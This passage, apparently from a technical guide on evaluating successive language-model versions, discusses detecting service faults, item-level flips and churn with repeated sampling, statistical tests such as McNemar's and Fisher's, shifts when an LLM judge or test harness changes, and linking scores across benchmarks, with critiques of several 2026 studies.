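- A fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips, affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

According to notes on Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, the routing error began on August 5 and at first affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, Anthropic changed how it distributed requests among its servers, which made the error much more common. Each fault caused different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints were hard to trace to a cause.

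An evaluator could watch for such faults by sending the service the same anchor items on a regular schedule. Several runs during normal operation would establish the usual flip rate, and the evaluator could then use McNemar's test to check whether later losses outnumber gains. The number of items needed depends heavily on how many requests a fault affects. Suppose 2.5% of items flip without a fault, and a fault turns a correct answer into a wrong one on 20% of the requests it affects. If it affects 16% of requests, accuracy falls by 3.2 points, and about 430 items give an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If it affects only 0.8%, accuracy falls by 0.16 points, and the evaluator needs about 82,000 items for the same chance.

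That calculation assumes that the fault affects each request independently. In the Anthropic case, once a user's request had gone to the wrong servers, later ones were likely to go there too, so an evaluator with one account might have seen no problem or a severe one. Several short runs from different accounts and at different times of day would be more informative than one long run. The evaluator should then compare whole runs instead of treating every item as independent.

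Some faults are easier to detect in the text of the answers than in the score. The corrupted answers included Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of English text. If that never happens in normal runs, a handful of cases would be strong evidence of a fault, even if accuracy had barely changed.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes the system fingerprint, a label that OpenAI returns with answers to help users track changes behind the service. A new fingerprint is a good reason to rerun the anchor items, though something else may have changed even if the fingerprint has not. If the model's weights are public, the evaluator can also run a private copy and compare its answers with those from the hosted service.

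An evaluator comparing two hosted versions should alternate between them over the same period so that temporary problems are more likely to affect both. A problem can still affect only one of them. On August 30, 2025, the corruption fault still affected Sonnet 4 but no longer affected Opus 4.1, so a comparison that day could have made Opus look better than it was. Repeating the comparison a few weeks later would have been a simple way to check whether it had.

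## Item-by-item comparisons of successive versions

In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, the new version gained 85 correct answers and lost 60. McNemar's test uses those counts to judge whether the new version is better on average. But a company whose product depends on some of the 60 lost questions needs to know whether the new version has become worse at them or would get many of them right on another try.

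### Negative flips and churn

An item that goes from right to wrong after an update is a negative flip, and one that goes from wrong to right is a positive flip. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) uses both terms for image classifiers and warns that negative flips can make a system behave unexpectedly. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, define the negative flip rate as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version gets wrong. In the example, this rate is 60 out of 600, or 10%. The churn, which also counts gains, is 14.5%.

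With only one answer per item from each version, neither figure separates changed behavior from noise. If both versions have an even chance of answering an item correctly, one will be right and the other wrong half the time. Two experiments from 2026 addressed this by sampling many answers to each item and comparing pass rates, the share of answers that were correct.

### Ten answers per item

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) applied the reliable change index to test items instead of patients. Four small open models each answered 2,000 MMLU-Pro items ten times at temperature 0.7. The items were split equally among physics, law, psychology and economics. The index measured each item's change in pass rate, with the usual cutoff of 1.96.

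| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% to 38.6% | 44.9% to 47.7% |
| Items reliably improved | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Items reliably worse | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| Churn | 21.3% | 28.0% |
| Median shift among changed items | 50 points | 90 points |

On these figures, each small gain in accuracy is the difference between two much larger shifts, one from wrong to right and the other from right to wrong. More than half of the items showed no change because both versions always got them right or both always got them wrong.

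Llama 3.1 got worse on more physics items than it improved on, and Qwen 3 did the same in law. Cacioli takes this as evidence of real training effects, since regression to the mean should affect all subjects alike. That holds only if the old version's pass rates were similar across subjects, because a subject in which that version happened to score unusually well would show more losses. The two families also changed on different items. Across the 431 items that could show change in both, the correlation between their index values was only 0.11.

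### One error band for every item

For the Llama pair, Cacioli used a standard error of 0.085 for every item, which gives a cutoff of 0.167. Each model answered each item ten times, so pass rates change in steps of 0.1, and a shift of two answers counts as reliable. But 0.085 is an average over many items that hardly vary and fewer that vary a lot. For an item with a true pass rate of 50%, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.25 / 10), or 0.22, more than two and a half times as large.

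The binomial distribution gives the chance that an item shifts by a given amount when nothing about the model has changed. These figures are not in Cacioli's paper:

| True pass rate | Shift of 2 or more answers | Shift of 3 or more answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 26% |
| 20% or 80% | 39% | 16% |
| 5% or 95% | 11% | 1% |

An unchanged item in the middle of the range would therefore count as reliably changed about half the time. Cacioli lists the single error band as a limitation but considers it cautious, because separate bands for easy and hard items flagged even more changes. Separate bands could easily flag more changes by being very narrow for items that are almost always right or almost always wrong, which would not make the single band any safer for items in the middle.

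The Llama counts are also inconsistent. The percentages in the table correspond to 426 changed items, but elsewhere the paper lists 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations, a total of 591. The analysis most likely used two different cutoffs. The published accuracy and reliability figures imply that pass rates across all 2,000 items have a standard deviation of about 0.43 for Llama 3 and 0.42 for Llama 3.1. Those values give a standard error of about 0.106 and a cutoff of 0.21, so an item must shift by three answers to count as changed. The smaller standard error of 0.085 requires a standard deviation of about 0.35, which could come from leaving out the items that never varied. For Qwen, both calculations put the cutoff between one and two answers, and the counts are consistent.

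The same reliability figures give a rough estimate of how much of the churn is noise. If nothing had changed between the Llama versions, at most about 6% of items would shift by three or more answers, compared with the 21% that Cacioli reports. At most about 16% would shift by two or more, compared with 30% under the looser count. For Qwen the corresponding figures are 5% and 28%. Noise therefore inflates the Llama churn but cannot account for all of it, and the Qwen figure is more reliable. Half of the changed Qwen items shifted by at least nine answers out of ten, which almost never happens by chance.

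### What swapping the labels tests

Cacioli tried to rule out noise with a permutation test, which shuffles the version labels many times and counts how many reliable changes appear by chance. The 95th percentile was 229 improvements and 229 deteriorations for Llama, and 299 of each for Qwen.

These numbers are almost exactly what coin tosses would give. The 95th percentile for heads is about 230 in 426 tosses and 299 in 560 tosses, the number of changed Qwen items. The shuffling therefore seems to have swapped all ten answers to an item at once. Such a swap turns an item that went from 2 correct answers to 7 into one that went from 7 to 2, which still counts as changed. The total number of changed items is therefore the same in every shuffle, and only the split between gains and losses varies. Such a test can show that gains outnumber losses, but not that churn exceeds noise.

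It also cannot find too many gains and too many losses at once, since more of one means fewer of the other. Cacioli nevertheless reports that both exceeded the Llama threshold of 229. That threshold is based on 426 items, but Cacioli compares it with totals of 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations. The counts for those 426 items are 220 improvements and 206 deteriorations, both below the threshold.

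Swapping whole items is a sound method for questions about the average. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) uses a test of this kind to ask whether an agent does better after editing itself. The researchers first ran each task with eight random seeds, close to Cacioli's ten answers per item. They found that almost all the spread in the differences between tasks was seed noise, so they increased the number of seeds to 48.

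To test churn, an evaluator has to shuffle the individual answers. Suppose the old version answered an item correctly 5 times out of 10 and the new version 7 times out of 10. The evaluator pools the 20 answers, splits them at random into two groups of ten, and does the same for every other item. Repeating this many times shows how many items would pass the cutoff if no pass rate had changed.

### What one answer misses

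Cacioli also compared the results with those from a single answer per version at temperature 0. Of the 425 Llama items with a reliable change in this comparison, 179 (42%) had the same single-answer score for both versions. Of the 329 items whose single-answer score changed, 83 (25%) showed no reliable change.

The second figure is the share of flips that occurred on items with no reliable change, although the paper describes it as the share of unchanged items that a single answer falsely flags. About 1,570 items showed no reliable change, so the share falsely flagged was only about 5%. Some of those flips may not be errors. A model that answers an item correctly 40% of the time at temperature 0.7 may always get it wrong at temperature 0, so a modest shift in pass rate can cause a lasting flip.

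Cacioli recommends at least three answers per item as an easy improvement, because three are enough for a reliability of 0.90. That reliability is high mainly because some items are much harder than others, so it does not mean that three answers can detect a change in one item. Even if an item goes from 0 out of 3 to 3 out of 3, the exact two-sided p-value is 0.10. With four answers per version, the p-value for a complete reversal is 0.03.

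### Fifty answers per item

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, repeated the experiment with commercial models and five times as many answers. They tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 50 times on each of 900 items. The items were 500 graduate-level knowledge questions from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad problems from the hard part of Omni-MATH, and 300 IFBench prompts with precise instructions, such as format constraints.

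Xu and Wu tested each item separately with Fisher's exact test, which holds fixed the total number of correct answers from the two versions and computes how often a random split would be at least as uneven as the observed one. If an item goes from 25 to 35 correct answers out of 50, the p-value is about 0.07; if it goes from 20 to 35, the p-value is about 0.005. Because they ran up to 500 tests per comparison, they used Benjamini and Hochberg's method to limit the false discovery rate to 5%. On SuperGPQA, an item then needed a p-value below roughly 0.007 to count as changed, which meant a shift of about 30 percentage points for an item near the middle of the accuracy range.

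They also required a shift of at least 20 points. This minimum matters mostly for items near 0 or 100%, where smaller shifts can be significant. For example, a fall from 50 correct answers out of 50 to 42 has a p-value of about 0.006 but is only 16 points. Lowering the minimum to 10 points raised the share of items counted as changed by no more than 2 points in any comparison.

| Upgrade | Test | Score change (points) | Reliably improved | Reliably worse |
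|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Omni-MATH | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| | Omni-MATH | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

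In each of the nine comparisons, 12% to 24% of items changed reliably, with changes in both directions. In the six where the average score rose, 4.4% to 8.3% of items got reliably worse.

Xu and Wu checked their method by shuffling individual answers within each item and rerunning the whole classification 1,000 times. The 95th percentile of the share of changed items was zero in all nine comparisons. This confirms that the method works as intended, though Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure almost guarantees that result, because it produces any false alarms in at most 5% of cases when no item has changed. When many items really have changed, a few of the others can still be wrongly classified as changed. Of the 457 changes Xu and Wu found, up to about 23 could be false on average.

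The method produces many more false negatives than false positives. On SuperGPQA, an item whose true pass rate rose from 50% to 70% would have only about a one-in-six chance of counting as reliably changed. If an item does not count as reliably changed, Xu and Wu classify it as inconclusive unless the 95% confidence interval for the change lies entirely within 20 percentage points of zero. Between 8% and 25% of items were inconclusive in each comparison.

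No single pair of answers could have established any of the 457 changes, because Fisher's test can never give a significant result with one answer per version. Xu and Wu also drew one answer at random from each set of 50 to see what an ordinary comparison would have shown. The two answers got the same score for 232 of the 457 changed items, and the score flipped in the wrong direction for another 18. Of the 396 flips in these draws, only 207 matched a reliable change in the same direction.

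These shares probably overstate the churn on a typical test, because Xu and Wu tried out 11 tests and kept only those on which many items had pass rates between 10% and 90%. On MMLU-Pro, only 2 of the 30 items they tried fell in that range. Strong models now get most of that test's items consistently right or consistently wrong, which leaves little room for measurable change.

### Strict and loose scoring

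IFBench has two official scoring rules. Strict scoring checks a response exactly as the model wrote it, while loose scoring removes some surface formatting before applying the same checks.

| | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict score | 62.8% | 64.6% | 60.7% |
| Loose score | 69.1% | 69.7% | 69.7% |

From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points and the loose score by 0.04. Almost all of the strict score's drop therefore came from responses that failed only on formatting. In Xu and Wu's breakdown of the 15,000 responses per model, format failures rose from 771 to 1,352, while responses that were wrong under both rules barely changed, from 4,528 to 4,534.

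Which score matters depends on whether a person or a program reads the output. A person may not notice stray formatting, but a program that expects an exact format may fail. The nearly unchanged loose score doesn't show that Sol met the same instructions as GPT-5.5, because gains and losses on different prompts could have canceled out in that score too.

### The missing control

Xu and Wu tested the models one after another, from GPT-5.4 to Sol, between July 30 and August 13, 2026. They randomized the order of the questions within each phase but did not retest earlier models. A temporary service fault during one phase would therefore look like a difference between versions. Shuffling the answers cannot detect such a fault, because it only shows that the two sets of 50 answers differ.

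The third upgrade, from GPT-5.4 to Sol, doesn't independently confirm the first two because it reuses their answers. Its score changes are the sums of theirs, apart from rounding. It does show that some changes reversed. On Omni-MATH, 23 of the 100 items changed reliably from GPT-5.4 to 5.5 and 24 from 5.5 to Sol, but only 15 from GPT-5.4 to Sol. GPT-5.5 may really have been better at some of these items than both GPT-5.4 and Sol, but a fault or a lucky setting during the GPT-5.5 phase would produce the same pattern.

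One known change to Sol came during the testing period, when OpenAI updated the model on August 6 without changing its name (*Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026). The update applied only to ordinary chats in ChatGPT, so it probably did not affect Xu and Wu's tests, which used the API.

A better design would test GPT-5.4 again at the end, or alternate between the models throughout. A 2023 comparison of GPT versions by Chen, Zaharia and Zou included a control of this kind. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Chen's team also measured how often the same version's answers differed when they repeated a question, and found rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. Xu and Wu released all their responses with timestamps, so other researchers could at least compare early and late answers from the same phase.

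### Whether flips have a null hypothesis

Kübler and colleagues argue that evaluators have no principled way to state a null hypothesis about the number of flips. Even harmless hardware changes flip some items, and theory does not predict how many. They therefore recommend testing only the direction of the flips, as McNemar's test does.

Repeated answers supply the missing null hypothesis, which is that each item has the same pass rate in both versions. If an item's pass rates are p₁ and p₂, two answers from the old version disagree with probability 2p₁(1 − p₁), and two from the new version with probability 2p₂(1 − p₂). Multiplying out the probabilities for one answer from each version gives

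flip rate between versions = average of the two flip rates within versions + (p₂ − p₁)²

The average of the last term over all items is zero only if no item's pass rate has changed. An evaluator can therefore run each version at least twice and check whether item results differ more between versions than between runs of the same version.

The formula also shows why the number of flips is a weak signal. If an item's pass rate rises from 50% to 70%, the flip rate is 50% within the old version and 42% within the new one, averaging 46%. The flip rate between the versions is 50%, only 4 points above that average. For an item that goes from always wrong to always right, the difference is 100 points. Flip counts therefore mostly detect complete reversals, and finding smaller shifts takes many answers per item.

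Kübler and colleagues are still right that extra flips need not mean damage. At temperature 0, moving a model to different chips can change which items it gets right, so the same-pass-rate hypothesis can be false without any important change in the model. To find out whether a model got worse overall, an evaluator should test whether more items flipped from right to wrong than from wrong to right, but identifying which items changed requires repeated answers to each one.

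### Predicting which items will get worse

If developers could predict negative flips, they could send risky requests to the old version or to a person. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs in six updates of open models, using six tests of multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. Some signals, such as a version's confidence in its answer, came from one version alone. Others compared the two versions, such as how much less probability the old version assigned to the new version's answer.

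They measured success as the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen negative flip as riskier than a randomly chosen item without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Among the MMLU-Pro items that the old version got right, low confidence in the new version scored 0.82 to 0.85. Across all items, it scored only 0.59 to 0.63. A developer usually doesn't know in advance which requests the old version would get right, so the lower range is the realistic one.

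The new version's confidence best predicted negative flips on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. Comparisons between versions helped more often on harder mathematics and programming, but the most useful comparison varied with the update. Combining signals rarely beat using the best one alone. The old version's low confidence predicted negative flips fairly well on MMLU-Pro but little better than chance on HumanEval, so difficulty for the old version does not fully explain which items got worse.

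Sheng and Lu then simulated sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. In one Gemma update, this repaired 29% of the negative flips on HumanEval and raised accuracy by 1.8 points, a net gain of 3 problems out of 164. In two other examples, the signals caught up to 40% of the negative flips, but there was no clear overall gain because the old version got some items wrong that the new one had right. Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results, so a developer who had to choose in advance would probably do worse.

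They also identified negative flips from one answer per version. Those answers are nearly repeatable at temperature 0, but a tiny difference may have caused some of the flips. Such flips are hard for any signal to predict, so the signals might perform somewhat better if flips were identified from repeated answers.

### When churn matters to a decision

A company choosing a model for a wide and changing mix of tasks can mostly rely on the average score. If the new version is better on a fair sample of those tasks, losses on some items matter little as long as the gains are worth more. Churn affects this decision mainly by making the average difference harder to measure.

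Changes on individual items matter much more to a company that already has a product built on the old version, because its prompts and software may depend on particular answers or formats. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual test of Claude versions in which Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data and Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when asked for Python. Either could break a product even if the new version solved more problems overall. In the same test, a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed one the next. The researchers suspect a silent change to the service, but a single repeat can't rule out ordinary variation between answers.

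Looking at individual items can also show why a score fell. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* compares GPT-5.5 with several configurations of GPT-5.6 on 711 business tasks, with five runs per task. Every GPT-5.6 configuration scored lower. On tasks that went from reliably passing to reliably failing, two thirds of the failures involved writing a wrong value or taking unnecessary actions, such as creating duplicate records. Almost none involved failing to find the right information. Five runs are enough to make a complete reversal convincing. A task with an even chance of passing under both versions would pass all five runs with the first and fail all five with the second only once in 1,024 tries.

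Some items are important enough to test individually, such as a question about a dangerous drug interaction or a command that deletes files. An evaluator should list these before seeing the results, because items picked for their large drops will tend to look better on a retest. Any other item that seems to have got worse needs a fresh set of answers before anyone acts on it. Detecting a fall from 70% to 50% on one item, with 80% power at the 5% level, takes about 90 answers from each version, so 20 such items would take about 3,600 answers, even without a correction for testing several items.

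## When the judge, the scoring rule or the test changes

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, July 2023) reported that the June version of GPT-4 was much worse than the March version at mathematics and programming when given the same questions. Much of the reported decline came from the numbers chosen for the mathematics questions and the way the code was scored, although GPT-4's behavior had also changed.

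### The GPT-4 dispute

In the first version of the paper, GPT-4 had to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Its accuracy fell from 97.6% for the March model to 2.4% for the June model (Scientific American, *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*). Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so always answering "yes" would have scored 100% and always answering "no" would have scored 0%. When they tested 500 composite numbers, the March model almost always guessed "prime" and the June model almost always guessed "composite".

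Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own. The revised paper also gives results without the instruction to reason step by step, and code scores after removing any text that isn't code:

| GPT-4's accuracy | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes (first version of the paper) | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 primes and 500 composites | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| The same, without the step-by-step instruction | 59.6% | 51.0% |
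| Counting happy numbers | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| The same, without the step-by-step instruction | 27.0% | 32.0% |
| Code exactly as written | 52% | 10% |
| Code after removing other text | 52% | 70% |

On the balanced set, the drop is 33 points instead of 95. The June version called nearly every number composite, which is correct for half of that set. The March version did better than Narayanan and Kapoor's account suggests. If it still got 97.6% of the primes right, it must also have got about 70% of the composites right.

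The two teams probably disagree because they chose different composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, which excludes about 95% of the composites in that range. The March version could apparently spot easy composites and guessed "prime" for the hard ones.

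The code test used 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website that checks programs automatically. The June version put formatting marks around its code, so the website couldn't run most of it. With the marks removed, the share of correct programs rose from 52% for the earlier version to 70% for the June version. That gain is only about 1.9 standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent, so the evidence that GPT-4 had become better at programming is modest. The marks were still a problem for any software that ran the code directly, like the formatting failures that lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's strict score.

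The June version often failed to follow the instruction to reason step by step, which is the clearest change that still holds up after the criticism. The average answer to a prime-number question shrank from 638 characters to 4. The same thing happened with happy numbers, which reach 1 if you repeatedly replace the number with the sum of its squared digits. Accuracy at counting them fell by 48 points with the instruction but rose by 5 without it.

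Narayanan and Kapoor also saw the June version ignore the instruction, but they distinguish a model's capability from its behavior in response to one prompt. In slides from October 2023, they still saw no evidence of lost capability and wrote that slightly different prompts could bring the capability out (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023). The best evidence for that would be a new prompt that restored the March scores, but until users found one, their old prompts gave worse answers.

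Formatting also made the June version look better on a test of questions that required several searches, where GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. In one example, the March version had found the right answer, but LangChain, the software that ran the test, couldn't read the answer because it was in the wrong format.

### Three ways a new judge can differ

When a model grades the answers, replacing it can change the scores too. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang had old and new versions of three judges grade the same machine-learning research proposals. They preregistered the experiment, fixing their methods before collecting each set of results. The 48 anchor proposals included 12 with known flaws and 12 without. They used a larger pool of 220 proposals, or 300 for Mistral, to check whether the results held more widely.

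| Judge upgrade | Average shift on anchors | Average shift on pool | Rank correlation, old and new judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 SD more lenient | 0.33 SD more lenient | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 SD stricter | 0.11 SD stricter | 0.51 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 SD more lenient | 0.45 SD more lenient | 0.18 |

The 95% interval for Gemma's shift on the pool runs from 0.03 SD more lenient to 0.26 SD stricter, so its direction is uncertain. The results contradict the common assumption that newer judges are always stricter. Giving both versions the same facts about each proposal barely narrowed the gaps, so a difference in background knowledge probably doesn't explain them.

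Zhang and Yang describe a judge's score as

score = g(w · z + b)

Here z is the judge's opinion of a proposal on each criterion, such as soundness or novelty, and w is the weight of each criterion. The constant b is the judge's general leniency, and g converts the total into a score. A new judge can differ in any of the three, and each difference needs a separate correction.

A change in b shifts the scale but keeps the proposals in the same order. The remedy is to recalibrate by using proposals graded by both judges to convert old scores into new ones. Qwen came closest to this case. A conversion fitted to 40 randomly chosen proposals typically removed about three quarters of the average gap. But it did little for individual proposals, because even a line fitted to the whole pool removed less than 8% of the variation in the gap from one proposal to another. Recalibration can therefore correct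 a model's average score while leaving many individual scores wrong.

A change in w alters the ranking. Two proposals that got the same score from the old judge may get different scores from the new one, so no formula can convert old scores into new ones. The evaluator has to rescore the old answers with the new judge or keep using the old judge. Gemma's scores changed in this way even though the average shift was small. Gemma 4 was 0.80 SD stricter than Gemma 3 on proposals that human reviewers had rated in the bottom third, and 0.43 SD more lenient on those in the top third. It also agreed with the reviewers better than any of the other five judges, so even a better judge can make old and new scores impossible to compare.

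If g becomes nearly flat, the judge's scores no longer separate good work from bad, and the evaluator should withhold them. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals in the pool the same score, so at least three quarters of any "top 30%" it selected would have to come from those tied proposals. The finding that 59% of the top 30% changed after the upgrade therefore depends as much on how the researchers broke ties as on the proposals.

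Mistral Small 3.2 still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, and it listed more defects in the flawed anchors than in the sound ones. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread in its scores, and it still distinguished good code from bad in a separate test. An evaluator therefore needs to check a judge with the actual prompt and on the kind of work it will grade.

### An audit before switching judges

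Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 calls, in which both judges score the anchors several times. The evaluator asks three questions in order:

1. Does the new judge give more than half of the anchors the same score, or fail to separate sound anchors from flawed ones by at least 0.30 SD? If so, withhold it.
2. Do the two judges' rankings agree less than each judge agrees with itself on a rerun? If so, rescore the old answers or keep the old judge.
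3. Do the two judges disagree about whether to accept more than 10% of the anchors? If so, recalibrate.

The thresholds are a proposal, since Zhang and Yang finalized them after seeing some of the data. They then tried the first and third on two new pairs of judges. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SD stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors, and the two disagreed on whether to accept 12.5% of them. The larger DeepSeek V4 model was 0.42 SD more lenient than the smaller one, and they disagreed on 16.7%. In both cases, the audit recommended recalibration.

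The second question would have given a different answer for the GPT pair. The rank correlation between the two judges was 0.85, lower than each judge's correlation with its own rerun (0.89 and 0.92), so the rule as written requires rescoring. Qwen's judges also fall short on this question. With only 48 anchors, the GPT pair's small gap could be due to chance, so an evaluator should put a confidence interval around the difference before rescoring everything.

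The anchors also need to resemble the work that the judge will grade. The anchors overstated Gemma's shift and understated GPT-5.5's, which was 0.73 SD on the pool. The two GPT judges disagreed on whether to accept 33% of the proposals in the pool, and recalibrating on the anchors cut this to 19%. About 24 anchors were enough to diagnose a working judge if they included both sound and flawed examples.

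A newer or larger judge isn't necessarily more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four releases of MiniMax on four sets of human judgments. In 18 comparisons between neighboring versions, corrected for multiple tests with Holm's method, the only significant gains came from replacing the smallest Qwen3 model with the next size up, on two of the sets. Neighboring MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 points when choosing the better of two answers, but this doesn't show they were equally good, because the researchers set no equivalence margin.

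Part of a judge's score can also come from the software that reads its verdicts. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate which of two answers was better. If the software couldn't read a judge's first verdict, it counted that verdict as a vote for answer A. Some pairs became about 30 points more accurate after debating. Some of that gain may have come from judges following the format better in later rounds, but the software kept no record of unreadable verdicts.

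### Crossing judges with models

Suppose a developer replaces the model and the judge at the same time, and the average score on a 10-point scale rises from 6.0 to 6.7. The developer still has the old model's answers, and the new judge gives them 6.4:

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old model's answers | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| New model's answers | not measured | 6.7 |

The new judge scores the old model's unchanged answers 0.4 points higher than the old judge did, so 0.4 of the apparent 0.7-point gain comes from the change of judge. The remaining 0.3 is the new model's lead when the new judge scores both models. This is the same correction as rerunning an old version with new software, but it takes less computation because only the judge has to run again.

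It also measures the judge's effect quite precisely, since both judges grade the same text. Suppose there are 200 answers, and the difference between the two judges' scores has a standard deviation of 1.0. The standard error is then 0.07 points, and the 95% interval for the judge's 0.4-point effect runs from 0.26 to 0.54. The difference between the two models' scores on the same prompt will usually vary more. If its standard deviation is 2.0, the 95% interval for the model's 0.3-point gain runs from 0.02 to 0.58.

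The missing score would show whether the new judge is equally lenient to both models. If the old judge gives the new model's answers a score of x, the two judges' estimates of the model's gain differ by

(6.7 − 6.4) − (x − 6.0) = 6.3 − x

Suppose the old judge gave the old model 6.0, and the new judge scores the new model 0.3 higher than the old one. If the old judge gives the new model 6.3, both judges' scores show the same gain. If it gives 6.0, its scores show no gain, and the new judge's 0.3 may come from a preference for something about the new model's style. If it gives 6.6, its scores show a gain of 0.6, twice the new judge's. When the judges disagree like this, the developer shouldn't simply average the two estimates. People need to grade a sample of the answers to show which judge is closer to the truth.

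The crossed design doesn't help if a judge gives nearly every answer the same score, because that judge will find almost no difference between any two models. The audit should therefore come first. The fourth score also can't be obtained if the old judge is no longer available. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, lost access to one judge during the study when its provider restricted it. In the same study, upgrading to a newer judge from the same family moved scores by up to 13% of the scale. Regularly regrading 20 fixed essays caught four of the five shifts between versions.

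Human grades on fixed answers can also separate the two causes while a product is running. In *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), the judge grades new answers from the product and periodically regrades anchors, a fixed set of answers that people graded before monitoring began. Changes in the product can't affect the anchors, so a growing gap between the judge's grades and the human grades on them suggests that the judge has changed. The method runs one betting test, of the kind described earlier, on the product and another on the anchors. If the anchor test raises an alarm before the product test does, or soon after, the method attributes the change to the judge.

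Li's method correctly identified a change of judge, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, in all 60 trials. A stricter grading prompt was harder to identify because it could set off the alarm for a product change first, but the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 trials. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every new grade, a common alternative, raised an alarm in 75% of trials where nothing had changed. However, if the product and the judge get worse together, Li's method identifies only the change in the judge.

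### Changing the test software

An evaluator can cross models with test software in the same way. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the organization moved from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a system from the UK AI Security Institute. METR tested five models with both on the same tasks:

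| Model | Vivaria (minutes) | Inspect (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

GPT-4o and o3 completed significantly more tasks with Vivaria than with Inspect, which suggests that Vivaria's prompts or tools suited them better. The other three models showed no significant difference. Opus 4.5's time horizon was 2.4 times Sonnet 4.5's with Vivaria and 1.6 times with Inspect, but the intervals are so wide that chance could explain the difference between these ratios. On a newer set of tasks, each of three models had almost the same time horizon with both systems.

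### Linking a new test to an old one

Evaluators replace tests when models get nearly everything right or when they find errors in the items. Scores on the old and new tests are then on different scales. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes connecting them through items that appear in both tests or through models that took both.

In the item response formula given earlier, a model's chance of success depends only on the difference between its ability and the item's difficulty. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty would change no prediction, so each test's scale has its own arbitrary zero. Evaluators can align the scales using anchor items, which appear on both tests. Suppose these items have an average difficulty of 1.0 on the old scale and −0.3 on the new one, because they were hard compared with the rest of the old test but are easy compared with the rest of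 the new one. The evaluator adds the difference, 1.3, to every ability on the new scale. If the old version's ability was 1.4 on the old scale and the new version's is 0.4 on the new scale, the new version's ability becomes 1.7, a gain of 0.3. If the spread of the anchors' difficulties also differs between the scales, the evaluator has to stretch one scale before shifting it.

*Growing Pains*, by Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, keeps the difficulties of earlier items fixed while estimating those of new ones, so the scale stays the same as the collection grows. Without such links, scores from before and after a change to the test may not be comparable. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) gives the example of a popular leaderboard from the company Hugging Face, whose first and second versions produced scores that were not directly comparable. One benchmark partly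 overlapped between the two versions and could have linked them.

The research organization Epoch AI links whole benchmarks through the models tested on them. Its Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The *Methodology* applies the same item response formula to whole benchmarks, so each one has a difficulty and a slope, the counterpart of an item's discrimination. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Someone who saw only the benchmark scores might think that the model had improved more than twice as much at the kind of task in ARC-AGI.

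Epoch AI sets the scale of its index by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Every other model's uncertainty is relative to these two. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that these two scores may change, which would alter other models' scores even if the models stayed the same. An evaluator comparing two versions should therefore take both scores from the same edition of the index. The FAQ also notes that a specialized model can score low even if it is very good in its own field.

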